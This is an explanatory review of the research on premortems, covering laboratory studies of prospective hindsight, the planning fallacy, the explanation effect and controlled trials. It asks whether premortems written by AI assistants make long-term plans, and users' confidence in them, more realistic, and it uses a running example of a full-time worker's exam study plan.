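# Premortems written by AI planning assistants: do they correct over-optimistic long-term plans?

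## What a premortem is and what planning optimism means

A premortem is a planning exercise in which people assume that their project has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it as a counterpart to the postmortem, which a team holds after something has gone wrong. It is meant to find faults in a new plan while they can still be fixed, and to reduce the planners' overconfidence. People now ask AI assistants for plans, and some ask for the premortem too. We don't yet know whether this makes long-term plans, or users' confidence in them, more realistic. Nobody appears to have published a trial that gives people a premortem written by an assistant and then tracks how their plans turn out, so most of the evidence is indirect.

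Suppose a user who works full time wants to pass a professional exam in eighteen months and asks an assistant for a plan. The assistant suggests twelve hours of study a week, about 936 hours in total, with two months for each of six modules and then six months of revision and practice papers. The schedule has no weeks off, no busy season at work and no allowance for a module that takes three months instead of two. This is an idealised plan, which assumes steady effort and few setbacks and leaves out the user's real constraints. The user then writes, "It is eighteen months from now and I failed the exam. Explain why." The assistant answers that overtime took up the weekday evenings in spring, the third module ran late and delayed everything after it, and the practice papers started too late to expose the weak topics.

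*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests a premortem for tasks that have high stakes or depend heavily on assumptions. Its worked example is a board deciding on a $5 million, three-year software expansion. The prompt tells the model to assume that approval led to failure in 18 months and to name the most likely cause. A fuller version also asks for the failure story, its early warning signs, the most dangerous failure, the biggest hidden assumption and a revised direction. The tutorial recommends this because assistants are designed to help and so may make weak plans feel stronger than they are. It doesn't test any of these suggestions, and it states that the general problem-solving principles it borrows, including premortems, are not evidence that a prompt works.

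The exam user has received an assistant-written premortem, in which a model generates the reasons and the user reads them. In a planner-written premortem, the people who will carry out the plan generate the reasons. An AI system can be involved in that kind too. In *Assigning AI*, Mollick and Mollick (2023) propose using a model as a coach for students, and one of their exercises has the AI guide students as they conduct a premortem before a team project.

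### Klein's procedure and the reason for it

Klein set out the procedure in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Collins, in *The premortem*, gives it in five steps:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each member, writing alone and in silence, lists every reason for the failure they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep back out of politeness or office politics.
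4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and the turn keeps going round until the team has recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Versions of the premortem differ in length and steps. The National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout on Klein's 2003 version, allows an hour for the session and three minutes for the writing. The team deals with the two or three most worrying items first and reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott (2023), who runs premortems at the American research organisation MITRE, takes less than half an hour and adds a second round of writing, in which people say what they could do themselves to reduce the chance of a fiasco.

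The second step distinguishes a premortem from an ordinary risk review. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The instruction to treat the outcome as settled, saying "it failed" rather than "it might fail", is the certainty frame. According to the National Weather Service handout, Klein argues that people who ask what could go wrong still assume the plan will work, which limits what they look for. Starting from a total failure is supposed to remove that limit. But participants know the announced failure is imagined, so it gives them no information about the odds, and none of the five steps has them estimate how likely failure is or check how similar projects turned out.

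Klein's other reason is that people tend to keep their doubts about a plan to themselves. McDermott describes a class that Klein taught at a conference in Orlando in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up, including McDermott's. Several people had noticed things that could have made the class harder to follow. Candour is particularly difficult at the start of a project, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, because the team is then at its most harmonious and criticism can look disloyal. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Strategic decisions*, a joint interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein called the premortem "a sneaky way" of getting people to play devil's advocate without meeting resistance. Once the leader has told the team to assume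 that the project failed, a team member shows intelligence by finding a cause that nobody else thought of.

In the same interview, Kahneman gave a separate reason for having people write before they talk, though he was speaking of meetings in general. When people independently guess how many coins are in a jar, their average guess gets better as more people guess, because their errors cancel out. If they hear each other first, later guesses move toward earlier ones and the errors no longer cancel out.

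One of Klein's examples, which Collins retells, shows the social mechanism. A team was building computer algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had so far said nothing pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that would solve this, which they had been reluctant to mention. The team added the shortcut, and the project succeeded.

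People in that room already knew the problem and its solution, and the exercise got them to speak up. The exam user has no colleagues to offend. The assistant also has no information about the user's spring overtime unless the user has mentioned it, so the reasons it lists would probably apply to anyone studying for an exam. Klein distinguished premortems from red teams, the outside groups that organisations bring in to attack a plan, partly because outsiders are expensive. An assistant's list seems closer to a very cheap red team's critique than to a concern raised by a colleague who had kept quiet.

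### The planning fallacy, base rates and calibration

Planning optimism is a loose name for several errors. The best documented is the planning fallacy, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own task will take, even when similar past tasks ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, illustrate it with academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday, intending to finish all the work in it, even though they know they have never got past the first job or two on previous weekends. People are optimistic about the forecast they are making now even though they are fairly pessimistic about their forecasts in general. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students reported that they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than they expected.

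Strictly, only the user can commit the planning fallacy, because the exam is the user's task, not the assistant's. The assistant's schedule can still be an idealised plan, and a user who accepts it adopts its optimistic assumptions.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, trace the fallacy to the kind of information people use. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as this exam, these modules and this job. Distributional information concerns how similar cases came out, and is usually called the base rate. Here that is how often similar plans succeed, such as the share of full-time workers starting on this exam who pass it within eighteen months. A base rate can also come from the user's own record of finishing courses on time. Planners rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, which makes them optimistic, partly because of how small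 risks combine. A building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. If the exam plan faces twelve independent disruptions, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

Their remedy is to take what they call an external approach, which means asking how long such projects usually last. For numerical forecasts they also offer a correction:

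corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. If a publisher's intuition is that a book will sell 12,000 copies, the average for its category is 4,000, and r is about 0.6, the publisher should forecast 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky noted that nobody had yet evaluated these procedures systematically.

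A premortem tries to work out how this particular plan might fail, which the external approach does not. By their classification, it is therefore an internal method, the kind they blamed for the bias. It could still help if a long list of causes makes the 46% feel more real. But a premortem doesn't supply the base rate, so a user who wants it has to ask for it separately.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives many plans an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. Calibration can also be tested with ranges. If someone is 98% sure that each of many numbers lies within a stated range, about 2% should fall outside. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the share outside was typically above 25%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, which Kahneman and Tversky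 attribute to repetition and prompt feedback. Someone planning eighteen months of study gets almost no repetition or prompt feedback.

### Five results that are easy to run together

People who recommend premortems often say that they "work". This can mean any of five things, none of which guarantees the next: the exercise produces more reasons, produces better reasons, lowers confidence, makes forecasts more accurate, or leads to a changed plan that somebody then carries out.

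The number of reasons is the easiest thing to measure, because a researcher only has to count them. The single experiment that Klein's article cites found about 30% more reasons but, as Collins points out, did not assess their quality. Better reasons would be ones that are true of the particular plan, or that turn out to be what goes wrong. An AI assistant can write forty reasons for failing an exam in a few seconds, so a high count is little evidence that its premortem is good.

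Lowering confidence improves a forecast only if confidence was too high, and only up to a point. The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. Suppose a premortem lowers a group of users' confidence in their plans from 90% to 50%. If 40% of the plans succeed, the group's score improves from 0.49 to 0.25. If 85% succeed, the score worsens from 0.13 to 0.25. Pessimism can also fail to make forecasts of completion times more accurate. When Buehler and colleagues asked students for deliberately pessimistic forecasts, the forecasts became less biased but no more accurate.

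Listing reasons for failure may not change the plan either. In the interview with Klein, Kahneman guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted would seldom stop it but would probably lead to some useful tweaks. Even those tweaks may miss the main problem. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) had ten teams run the exercise early in a year-long project. The teams averaged about 18 reasons for failure each and nearly as many mitigations. Excessive complexity was prominent among the reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Even when a plan is revised, the user may not follow it. The exam user might cut the schedule to nine hours a week and then study for five.

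### What an assistant-written premortem could change

When an AI assistant writes the premortem, "the plan became more realistic" could mean a change in the plan's text, in the model's own probability estimate or in the user's belief.

Changes to the plan's text are the easiest to see, because anyone can compare the two versions. After listing the reasons for failure, the assistant may rewrite the schedule with catch-up weeks, a lighter spring and practice papers from the fourth month. The new version is more realistic only if these changes match the user's actual constraints. For example, a spare week in August doesn't help someone who works overtime in April.

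The model's probability is the number it gives when the user asks how likely the plan is to succeed. This number might fall from 80% before the premortem to 55% after it. The lower number could be a better forecast, or the model could have lowered it only because its instructions were to assume failure. Telling which is true requires many plans with known outcomes, so that the probabilities from before and after the premortem can be scored against what happened.

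The user relies on their own belief when deciding whether to pay the exam fee, turn down other work or keep a fallback, and that belief may not change when either of the others does. A user may skim the list, find it generic and stay 90% sure, or may even become more confident. Kahneman remarked in the interview that people feel confident when they can construct a simple and coherent story, however poorly grounded it is. A schedule revised after a premortem makes a more convincing story than the original. Suppose the revision raises the real chance of passing from 50% to 60%, but the exercise reassures the user, who goes from 70% sure to 90% sure. The plan is better, but the user now overestimates the chance of passing by 30 points instead of 20.

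## Laboratory studies of explaining an outcome assumed to be certain

The laboratory evidence for premortems begins with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, summarises the study as finding that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", a figure that people who recommend premortems often repeat.

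### The 30% figure

Klein's word "correctly" conflicts with Collins's account, in which the 30% is only a count. The figure compares people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen.

A list with 30% more reasons may not identify any more real weaknesses in a plan. Suppose a user preparing for an exam lists ten things that might go wrong, four of which are real weaknesses in the plan, and adds three more after assuming that the exam went badly. The list is now 30% longer, but it could contain anywhere from four to seven real weaknesses, depending on the three additions.

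Klein's wording is also hard to make sense of when the outcome is imaginary. Nobody can mark a reason for the exam failure as correct, because the failure hasn't happened. A researcher could ask experts how plausible each reason is, or wait to see which plans fail and why, but counting reasons involves neither. Collins's reading therefore seems much safer.

The Alliance for Decision Education has since misstated the claim further. In its guide to running a premortem, it credits the 1989 study with showing that people have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes when they imagine that an event has already occurred. This turns an increase in the number of reasons into a probability of predicting what will happen. A 30% chance would also be worse than a coin toss for guessing whether a plan will succeed or fail.

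So the 30% figure is evidence that people write more when they treat an outcome as settled. It is hard to tell whether even this applies to an eighteen-month study plan, because neither Klein nor Collins reports who the participants were, what events they explained or how much the effect varied between them.

It is also unclear whether certainty or timing produced the 30% increase. Moving from "it might fail" to "it failed" makes the failure certain and puts it in the past, but either change can occur without the other. Someone waiting for the result of last week's exam can ask why they might have failed, which is an uncertain failure in the past. A person who assumes they will definitely fail an exam next year is imagining a certain failure in the future. Collins describes the 30% as an effect of certainty, while Klein mentions only imagining that the event has already occurred, and neither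 gives separate figures for certainty and timing. If certainty produced the increase, prompting an assistant with "this plan will fail, explain why" should work about as well as asking it to look back from eighteen months ahead.

### Which reasons people give

The timing of an imagined outcome may affect the kind of cause people name. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), participants imagined themselves or another person succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. In a second study, which included a time delay, students explained their own exam results. The researchers measured eight types of cause and concluded that the change over time was in how stable the causes were. A lack of aptitude for the subject would be a stable cause of failure, while a heavy cold on the day would be an unstable one.

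This matters to planners because the remedies differ. The exam user can schedule study around overtime in April, but a persistent weakness in mathematics would require more hours throughout, or perhaps a different exam. A list could therefore grow by 30% and still lead the user to the wrong remedy.

In a series of studies, Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, found that premortems reduced overconfidence, but that participants tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and gave less weight to their own skill and effort. For the exam user, this might mean a list that includes overtime and an unusually hard paper but leaves out the free evenings when the user could study but doesn't. Such a list can still justify some spare weeks and a lower estimate of success, but it gives the user little reason to change how they study,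 and it misses something important if lack of effort is a common cause of failure.

### Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

Explaining an outcome also makes it seem more probable. People who explain how a hypothetical event could happen then rate it as more likely than people who have not explained it, a result called the explanation effect.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, credit Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz (1977) with the first demonstration. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why an event might have followed, such as the patient's suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps. Although they knew the event was hypothetical, they came to believe that the patient was more likely to do what they had explained.

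Writing the explanation may have led some participants to notice details they had missed, which would be a good reason to change their judgements. This is unlikely to account for all of the change, because their judgements moved towards the event they had explained, and the exercise gave them no new facts about the patient.

Other researchers found the effect in predictions about elections, sporting events and people's own futures. Sherman and colleagues had participants explain a hypothetical success on an anagram task, and the participants then thought success more likely. The effect can last. A week after Anderson had people explain social theories, they were still more confident that the theories were valid. Hirt and Markman cite several experiments in which explaining an outcome influenced people's later behaviour. These findings don't establish whether explaining one's own failure would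 make a planner more careful or more discouraged.

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these studies and proposed a reason for the effect. In his account, people explain a possibility by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, what information they look for and how they weigh the evidence, in ways that favor that possibility over the alternatives. If the exam user scored 55% on a practice paper in the first month, the score looks like an early warning to someone explaining a failure and like a decent start to someone explaining a pass. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

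A premortem asks the planner to assume that the plan has failed. If Koehler is right, this should make failure seem more likely even when the plan is sound and the planner learns nothing. Imagine two users who are each 80% sure their plan will succeed. The first has a 75% chance and the second a 35% chance, and a premortem lowers both users' confidence to 60%. Their average confidence is now close to their average chance of 55%, so a researcher looking only at averages would see a clear improvement. But the first user is now too pessimistic, the second is still far too optimistic, and neither has learned whether their own plan is weak.

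A premortem can still be useful, because planners rarely start from a neutral position. Someone who has just drawn up a plan has in effect explained how they will succeed, and someone who has read an assistant's plan has received such an explanation. Tešić and Hahn note that research has consistently found that giving people an explanation for an event increases their confidence in it. On this view, a premortem offsets a bias that planning created.

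There is some experimental support for that idea. Explaining the opposite outcome as well reduces the explanation effect in several experiments, and *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* classes the premortem as a modified version of this "think of the opposite" strategy. Hirt and Markman wanted to know why the strategy works. They considered three possibilities, which they illustrate with a special education pupil who joins an ordinary class and whose schoolwork might improve, stay the same or get worse:

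- People average the outcomes they have explained. Those who explain "improve" and "stay the same" should then end up more hopeful than those who explain "get worse" and "stay the same".
- Explaining two outcomes leaves people confused. Both groups should then choose the middle of the scale and report low confidence in their answer.
- Explaining a second outcome prompts people to imagine others for themselves. Both groups should then settle on whichever outcome is easiest to imagine, and be fairly confident about it.

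Across three experiments, participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes and then judged what was likely. In the first two, explaining two outcomes reduced the bias even when the outcomes were not opposites, which supported the idea that people go on to imagine further outcomes. In the third, the benefit depended on how plausible participants found the alternative.

If these results apply to plans as well as judgement tasks, they suggest changing the usual premortem instructions. In Klein's version, the leader announces a spectacular failure, which some planners may find hard to believe, and asks only about that outcome. The user planning for exams might benefit more from also explaining a plausible near miss, such as passing four of the six modules in time.

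### When a long list is reassuring

Listing more reasons for failure can make someone more confident if the reasons are hard to find. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues had people recall either six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour. The people who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive. Finding twelve was difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

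In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) tested whether the same thing happens with forecasts about a real exam. They randomly assigned 227 psychology students to take part 28 days before the exam, a few minutes before it or just after learning their grades. Some students listed either three or twelve things that "may lead" them to do well, others did the same for doing poorly, and a control group listed nothing. Students who already had their grades listed what "may have led" to the result. The students then rated their chance of success and estimated how much time they would spend studying and how long before the exam they would finish.

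Sanna and Schwarz averaged the two answers about studying into a single score in days, where a higher score means a more optimistic forecast. Control students, who answered minutes before the exam and could report what they had actually done, averaged 0.3.

| What students listed 28 days before the exam | Average study forecast (days) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| Three reasons for doing poorly | 1.1 |
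| Twelve reasons for doing poorly | 4.5 |
| Three reasons for doing well | 4.7 |
| Twelve reasons for doing well | 1.4 |

Asking students for three reasons for doing poorly removed about four fifths of the gap between their forecasts and what the comparison group reported, but asking for twelve removed none of it. Asking for twelve reasons for doing well made students almost as cautious as asking for three reasons for doing poorly. Students asked for twelve reasons listed about ten on average and rated the task's difficulty at 9.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the shorter task.

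Confidence in the exam result followed a similar pattern. Four weeks ahead, students who listed three reasons for doing poorly rated their chance of success at 6.9 out of 11, compared with 8.2 in the control group. Confidence normally falls as an exam approaches. Minutes before the exam, control students averaged only 7.0, but students who had just listed twelve reasons for doing poorly averaged 8.0.

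Only 64 students made forecasts four weeks ahead, about 13 for each row of the table, so the exact sizes of the effects deserve little weight. Sanna and Schwarz attribute the reversal to how difficult the task felt, but it might also be due to the quality of the reasons. A tenth reason for failing an exam is probably weaker than the third, and a list padded with weak reasons might reassure people. Nobody rated the reasons for quality, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. They have different implications for a premortem written by an assistant, because the user reads the weak reasons but doesn't have to struggle to produce them.

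The results also make the 30% figure harder to interpret. If the certainty frame makes reasons come to mind more easily, people may write more of them and become less confident. But if people write more because they are straining to find reasons, the last few could cancel the effect of the first few. Klein's procedure may protect people from this reversal because it lets them stop when they run out of reasons, whereas asking for twenty reasons would be riskier.

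Sanna and Schwarz asked students to list things that "may lead" to a poor result, without asking them to assume that result was certain. Listing three was enough to change the students' forecasts substantially. Assuming failure therefore seems unnecessary for reducing optimism, though it might add to the effect.

Listing reasons for failure can also make people overcorrect. Sanna and Schwarz asked students who already had their grades what they would have predicted beforehand. Students who had done well and listed nothing put their chance of success at 9.5, higher than the 8.2 that control students gave four weeks ahead. This is ordinary hindsight bias, the feeling of having known all along. Students who had done well but listed three reasons for doing poorly put it at 6.7, an error in the opposite direction.

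### Whether the forecasts and the reasons were right

The explanation experiments provide little evidence about accuracy. Researchers treat an estimate as biased if it differs from the estimates of people who did not explain the outcome, so removing the bias means matching estimates that can also be wrong. Participants in Ross and colleagues' study judged hypothetical events, so there were no outcomes against which to score their estimates.

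Sanna and Schwarz studied a real exam, but they compared one group's average forecast with another group's average report. These averages can match even when individual forecasts are wrong. If three students will finish studying zero, one and two days before an exam, and they forecast two, one and zero, the average forecast is exactly right, but two students are wrong by two days. Listing three reasons for failure may therefore have made the exam forecasts less biased without making them more accurate, as with the deliberately pessimistic forecasts that Buehler and colleagues collected.

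Sanna and Schwarz also do not report asking the students whether the reasons they wrote down, such as "I may not study enough", came true. The exam was at most four weeks away, so the students could have answered after taking it.

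## Controlled trials of premortems on human plans

Sanna and Schwarz asked students to forecast an exam but didn't give them a plan to examine. Since Klein's 2007 article, a few researchers have given people a plan, or had them set a goal, and compared a premortem with another exercise. Such trials are scarce, given how popular the technique is. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, got 278,000 results from a Google search on premortems but described only five empirical studies. How much a planner can learn from each trial depends heavily on what the researchers compared the premortem with.

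### A flu plan and the rebound in confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Klein devised the premortem, so this was not an independent test. One group did a premortem, one listed the plan's pros and cons, one listed only cons, one wrote a critique, and one served as a control.

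Confidence in the plan fell most in the premortem group. According to Collins, it fell about twice as much there as in the groups that listed pros and cons, or cons alone.

The cons-only group is the most useful comparison, because those students also wrote down what was wrong with the plan. If a premortem lowers confidence twice as far as listing cons does, about half of its effect may come from thinking about faults, which anyone can do with a plain list. Veinott and colleagues credit the certainty frame as well as the focus on reasons for failure. But the two sets of instructions also ask for different things. A lockdown can be expensive and unpopular and still stop an outbreak, so a student listing cons may write down several that have no bearing on whether the plan works, while a student explaining a failure has to name things that would cause it. To isolate the certainty frame, the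 researchers needed a group that listed reasons the plan *might* fail. The 1989 experiment made roughly that comparison, but it counted reasons and did not measure confidence in a plan.

After rating the plan, the students wrote solutions, and their confidence went back up, most of all in the premortem group. This rebound has at least three possible interpretations.

The most mundane explanation is that the premortem group had lost the most confidence and so had the most to regain. Suppose everyone starts at 80%, a premortem lowers confidence to 60%, and a list of cons lowers it to 70%. If writing solutions restores three quarters of the loss, the premortem group rises 15 points to 75% and the cons group rises 7.5 points to 77.5%. The premortem group rebounds more, but the gap between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, so most of the premortem's extra effect is gone.

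The rebound might also be justified, because people should be more confident in a plan once its faults are repaired. But the students only wrote their solutions down. Nobody had agreed to adopt them or checked that they would work.

Koehler's account of the explanation effect suggests that writing solutions could raise confidence even if the solutions are poor, because the writer is explaining how the plan will succeed. To test whether the recovery in confidence is justified, researchers could have experts rate the solutions, then check whether confidence rose more in students whose solutions were good.

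The rebound matters because few planners stop after listing possible failures. Klein's procedure ends with the project manager looking for ways to strengthen the plan, so people act on the confidence they have after thinking of fixes. It isn't clear whether the students who did a premortem ended up less confident in the flu plan than they were at the start.

The exam user could go through the same cycle in ten minutes. Overtime will take up the spring evenings, so the user decides to study at weekends instead and feels better. This is reasonable if the weekends are free, but weekend study after a sixty-hour week can fail too, and the user has not done a premortem on the new plan.

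### Imagined failure against imagined success

Vividly imagining any future outcome, good or bad, may change how people feel about a plan. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested this by adding a group that imagined success. Their 53 students read an email, supposedly from their university's IT department, which reported a possible security breach and gave them five days to change their password or lose access to the network. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed and how well they understood it. One group then assumed that the plan had failed completely and gave reasons. A second group did a "promortem", which meant assuming complete success and giving reasons for it, and a control group did a filler task. Everyone then rated the plan again.

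Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two. The researchers report an effect size of *d* = 0.81, or about four fifths of a standard deviation. That would be a large effect, but each group had only about 18 students. If the figure compares two groups of that size, the data are compatible with effects from about 0.1, which is negligible, to about 1.5, which is very large.

The filler group helps to show which exercise caused the gap in confidence between students who imagined failure and those who imagined success. Without it, the researchers could not have told whether the gap came entirely from success stories making people more confident. Only the premortem group differed from the filler group, which fits the idea that people who have just read a plan already assume it will work, so imagining success adds little. With so few students, though, the study could easily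 have missed a modest rise in confidence after imagining success.

Students' ratings of how well they understood the plan followed a similar pattern, though the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .077). It would be interesting if it held up, because a student who tries to explain why a password deadline failed may realise that they don't know what happens to people who are travelling that week, or how IT will reach someone who ignores the email. Finding such a gap is a good reason to be less confident, whereas the explanation effect alone would lower confidence even if the student found no gaps.

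In a second experiment, 43 students did premortems either alone or with group discussion. Keysor and colleagues had expected groups to lose more confidence, but found no significant difference (*p* = .772). This is mildly encouraging for someone planning alone, but it is weak evidence that groups add nothing, because an experiment of this size would usually miss a true difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. Klein also designed the premortem for teams whose members have invested months in a project and have a manager in the room. The students had little reason to hold back in front of each other, because their careers didn't depend on the password plan.

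In the first experiment, the students gave their second ratings before they wrote solutions. The effect of 0.81 therefore measures the drop when ratings were at their low point, the same stage at which Veinott and colleagues had found a large drop. It doesn't show how much of the drop would have remained after the students wrote solutions.

### The quality of the risks that teams find

Students can lose confidence in a plan without finding its real problems. To test whether premortems help people find those problems, researchers need to judge the reasons people give for why a plan might fail. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) used expert judges and a real case in *How to catch a black swan*.

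The researchers recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. According to Dickinson, 51 people used the premortem and 50 used brainstorming. After training in their technique, every team worked on the same proposal to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. A contact fuse goes off when the torpedo hits its target, while a proximity fuse goes off nearby. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan.

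A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, rated each risk for creativity and plausibility and each proposed change for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" only if it scored above 70 on both ratings. The panel also knew what had gone wrong in the historical project behind the scenario, so it could check whether a team had named the "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original planners had missed.

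The premortem teams identified more quality risks, proposed better changes to the plan, and were more successful at naming the historical black swans. Of all the trials' results, this last one comes closest to showing that a premortem finds the reasons a plan really fails, and it is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons.

The trial still used only one case, and each team submitted one set of answers, so the comparison rests on roughly ten teams a side. Gallop, in a dissertation with the same title, reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that it was not superior in others. Besides judging the teams' work, the researchers observed how people collaborated and surveyed them about it.

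The scoring also suits some plans better than others, because a risk had to be creative to count as a quality risk. That makes sense for a weapons programme, where engineers already have checklists of ordinary risks and want help finding others. But the exam user's plan will probably fail for ordinary reasons, such as tiredness and overtime. A panel would rate "I stopped studying after a bad week" high for plausibility but low for creativity, so it would not count. A technique that is good at finding surprising risks may have no advantage at finding ordinary ones.

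Brainstorming may also have been a weak comparison. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than the same number of people working alone. Klein's procedure begins with everyone writing alone in silence. If Gallop's premortem teams did this, some of their advantage may have come from the silent writing rather than from imagining failure. A brainstorming team that wrote first and talked afterwards would have been a fairer comparison. The exam user wouldn't gain anything from the silent writing step, because someone planning alone already works in silence.

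The same doubt applies to an experiment by Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), which Dickinson describes. They had 111 auditors from a large accounting firm look for fraud risks, and those who used a premortem identified more risks, and risks of higher quality, than those who brainstormed. Auditors look for faults in other people's accounts, so they were probably not overconfident about a plan of their own. The result suggests that premortems can help people search for problems even when optimism isn't the obstacle.

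A worst-case scenario exercise is a harder test for the premortem because it also asks people to imagine things going badly. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the two methods in two experiments. In one, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the methods produced about the same number of solutions and reasons the plan might fail. In the other, 82 people evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons.

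The premortem may have an advantage on unfamiliar plans but not on plans people made themselves. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, it is unclear whether the advantage would extend to the exam user. The assistant wrote the schedule, so the plan is new to the user, but the user already knows the job, habits and free evenings it depends on.

### Plans that people carried out

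In all the experiments described so far, people only judged a plan. *Premortem light* (2016) describes a trial in which the planners also had to carry out their plans. Forty-eight members of Michigan Tech's Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students as military officers, tackled six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half.

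With the premortem, the teams made better plans, made fewer errors, and were less likely to get stuck on one approach to a problem. The premortem did not make the course take longer overall.

This is good evidence for two reasons. Each team was compared with itself, so the result can't be due to the better teams happening to get the premortem. The premortem was also compared with the usual method of checking plans, which is a harder test than comparing it with no checking at all. But there were few teams, and the cadets knew when they were using the new technique, which may have made them try harder.

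The larger difficulty is that the result may apply less well to long plans. A cadet who foresees a problem with a field challenge runs into it very soon, while the warning is fresh and teammates are watching. The exam user who foresees in October that they will work overtime in spring has to remember the warning in April, when they are tired. Errors on the course are also usually things people do, such as breaking a rule, whereas long personal plans more often fail because people gradually stop doing things.

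Dickinson describes a longer trial, in which Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford (2017) studied 187 undergraduates in six classes. Members of teams that held a premortem got better at seeing each other's perspectives, both early on and throughout the semester, and the teams took steps to improve their results. This setting is closer to the exam user's situation than a field challenge is, but the students again worked in teams, and someone studying alone would not benefit from understanding teammates better. If the researchers assigned whole classes to each method, the comparison also depends on how similar the six classes were at the start.

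Talking through a task beforehand may help even if nobody assumes failure. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses what it expects, what result it wants, what could help, what could get in the way, and what it will do. They gave 119 teams of three a fixed time to solve as many puzzles as they could, and some of the teams held a preview first. On average, those teams performed and communicated better than the rest. Schollaert and colleagues contrast the preview with the premortem, which they see as concentrating on failure and how to avoid it. The comparison teams held no preview at all, so the trial can't show that these five questions are better than any other discussion. But it does make it harder to credit imagined failure when a team does well after a premortem, because the team has also spent time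 thinking about the task.

None of these trials lasted close to eighteen months. Roose and colleagues studied game developers with year-long projects but had no comparison group. EFCOG, an association of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed records of 39 premortems at a nuclear site but did not run a trial.

For longer projects, Dickinson proposes holding a second session, a "midmortem", halfway through. The idea draws on Gersick (1988), who followed eight task forces and found that they settled into a way of working at their first meeting and kept to it until about the midpoint, when they became open to change. The only evidence for the midmortem is feedback from 14 executive MBA students. One attraction for the exam user is that by the ninth month they can compare the plan with a record of hours studied and modules finished, as well as with an imagined failure.

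### Personal goals and self-serving blame

The trials closest to the exam user's situation are those that Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, because each participant worked alone on something of their own. There were three main studies, which the researchers preregistered (they committed to a design and analysis in advance), and a small pilot. In total, 2,345 people took part online:

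- 937 predicted the results of basketball playoffs in the NBA.
- 708 made predictions about fantasy football.
- 615 worked on a health goal.
- 85 solved anagrams, in the pilot.

Participants set a goal or made a prediction, then listed at least two reasons for an outcome. The premortem group explained a bad outcome, the "preparade" group explained a good one, and the "preflection" group explained an outcome that the instructions did not describe as good or bad. A control group skipped the exercise. Each study used three of these four conditions. Participants also rated their confidence and had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

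The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly in comparison with the preparade. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the poster marks which differences were statistically significant but doesn't give the averages. In a study of 937 people split three ways, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect Keysor and colleagues reported, is enough to reach significance. The larger samples make it more believable that premortems lower confidence, but they don't show that the drop is large.

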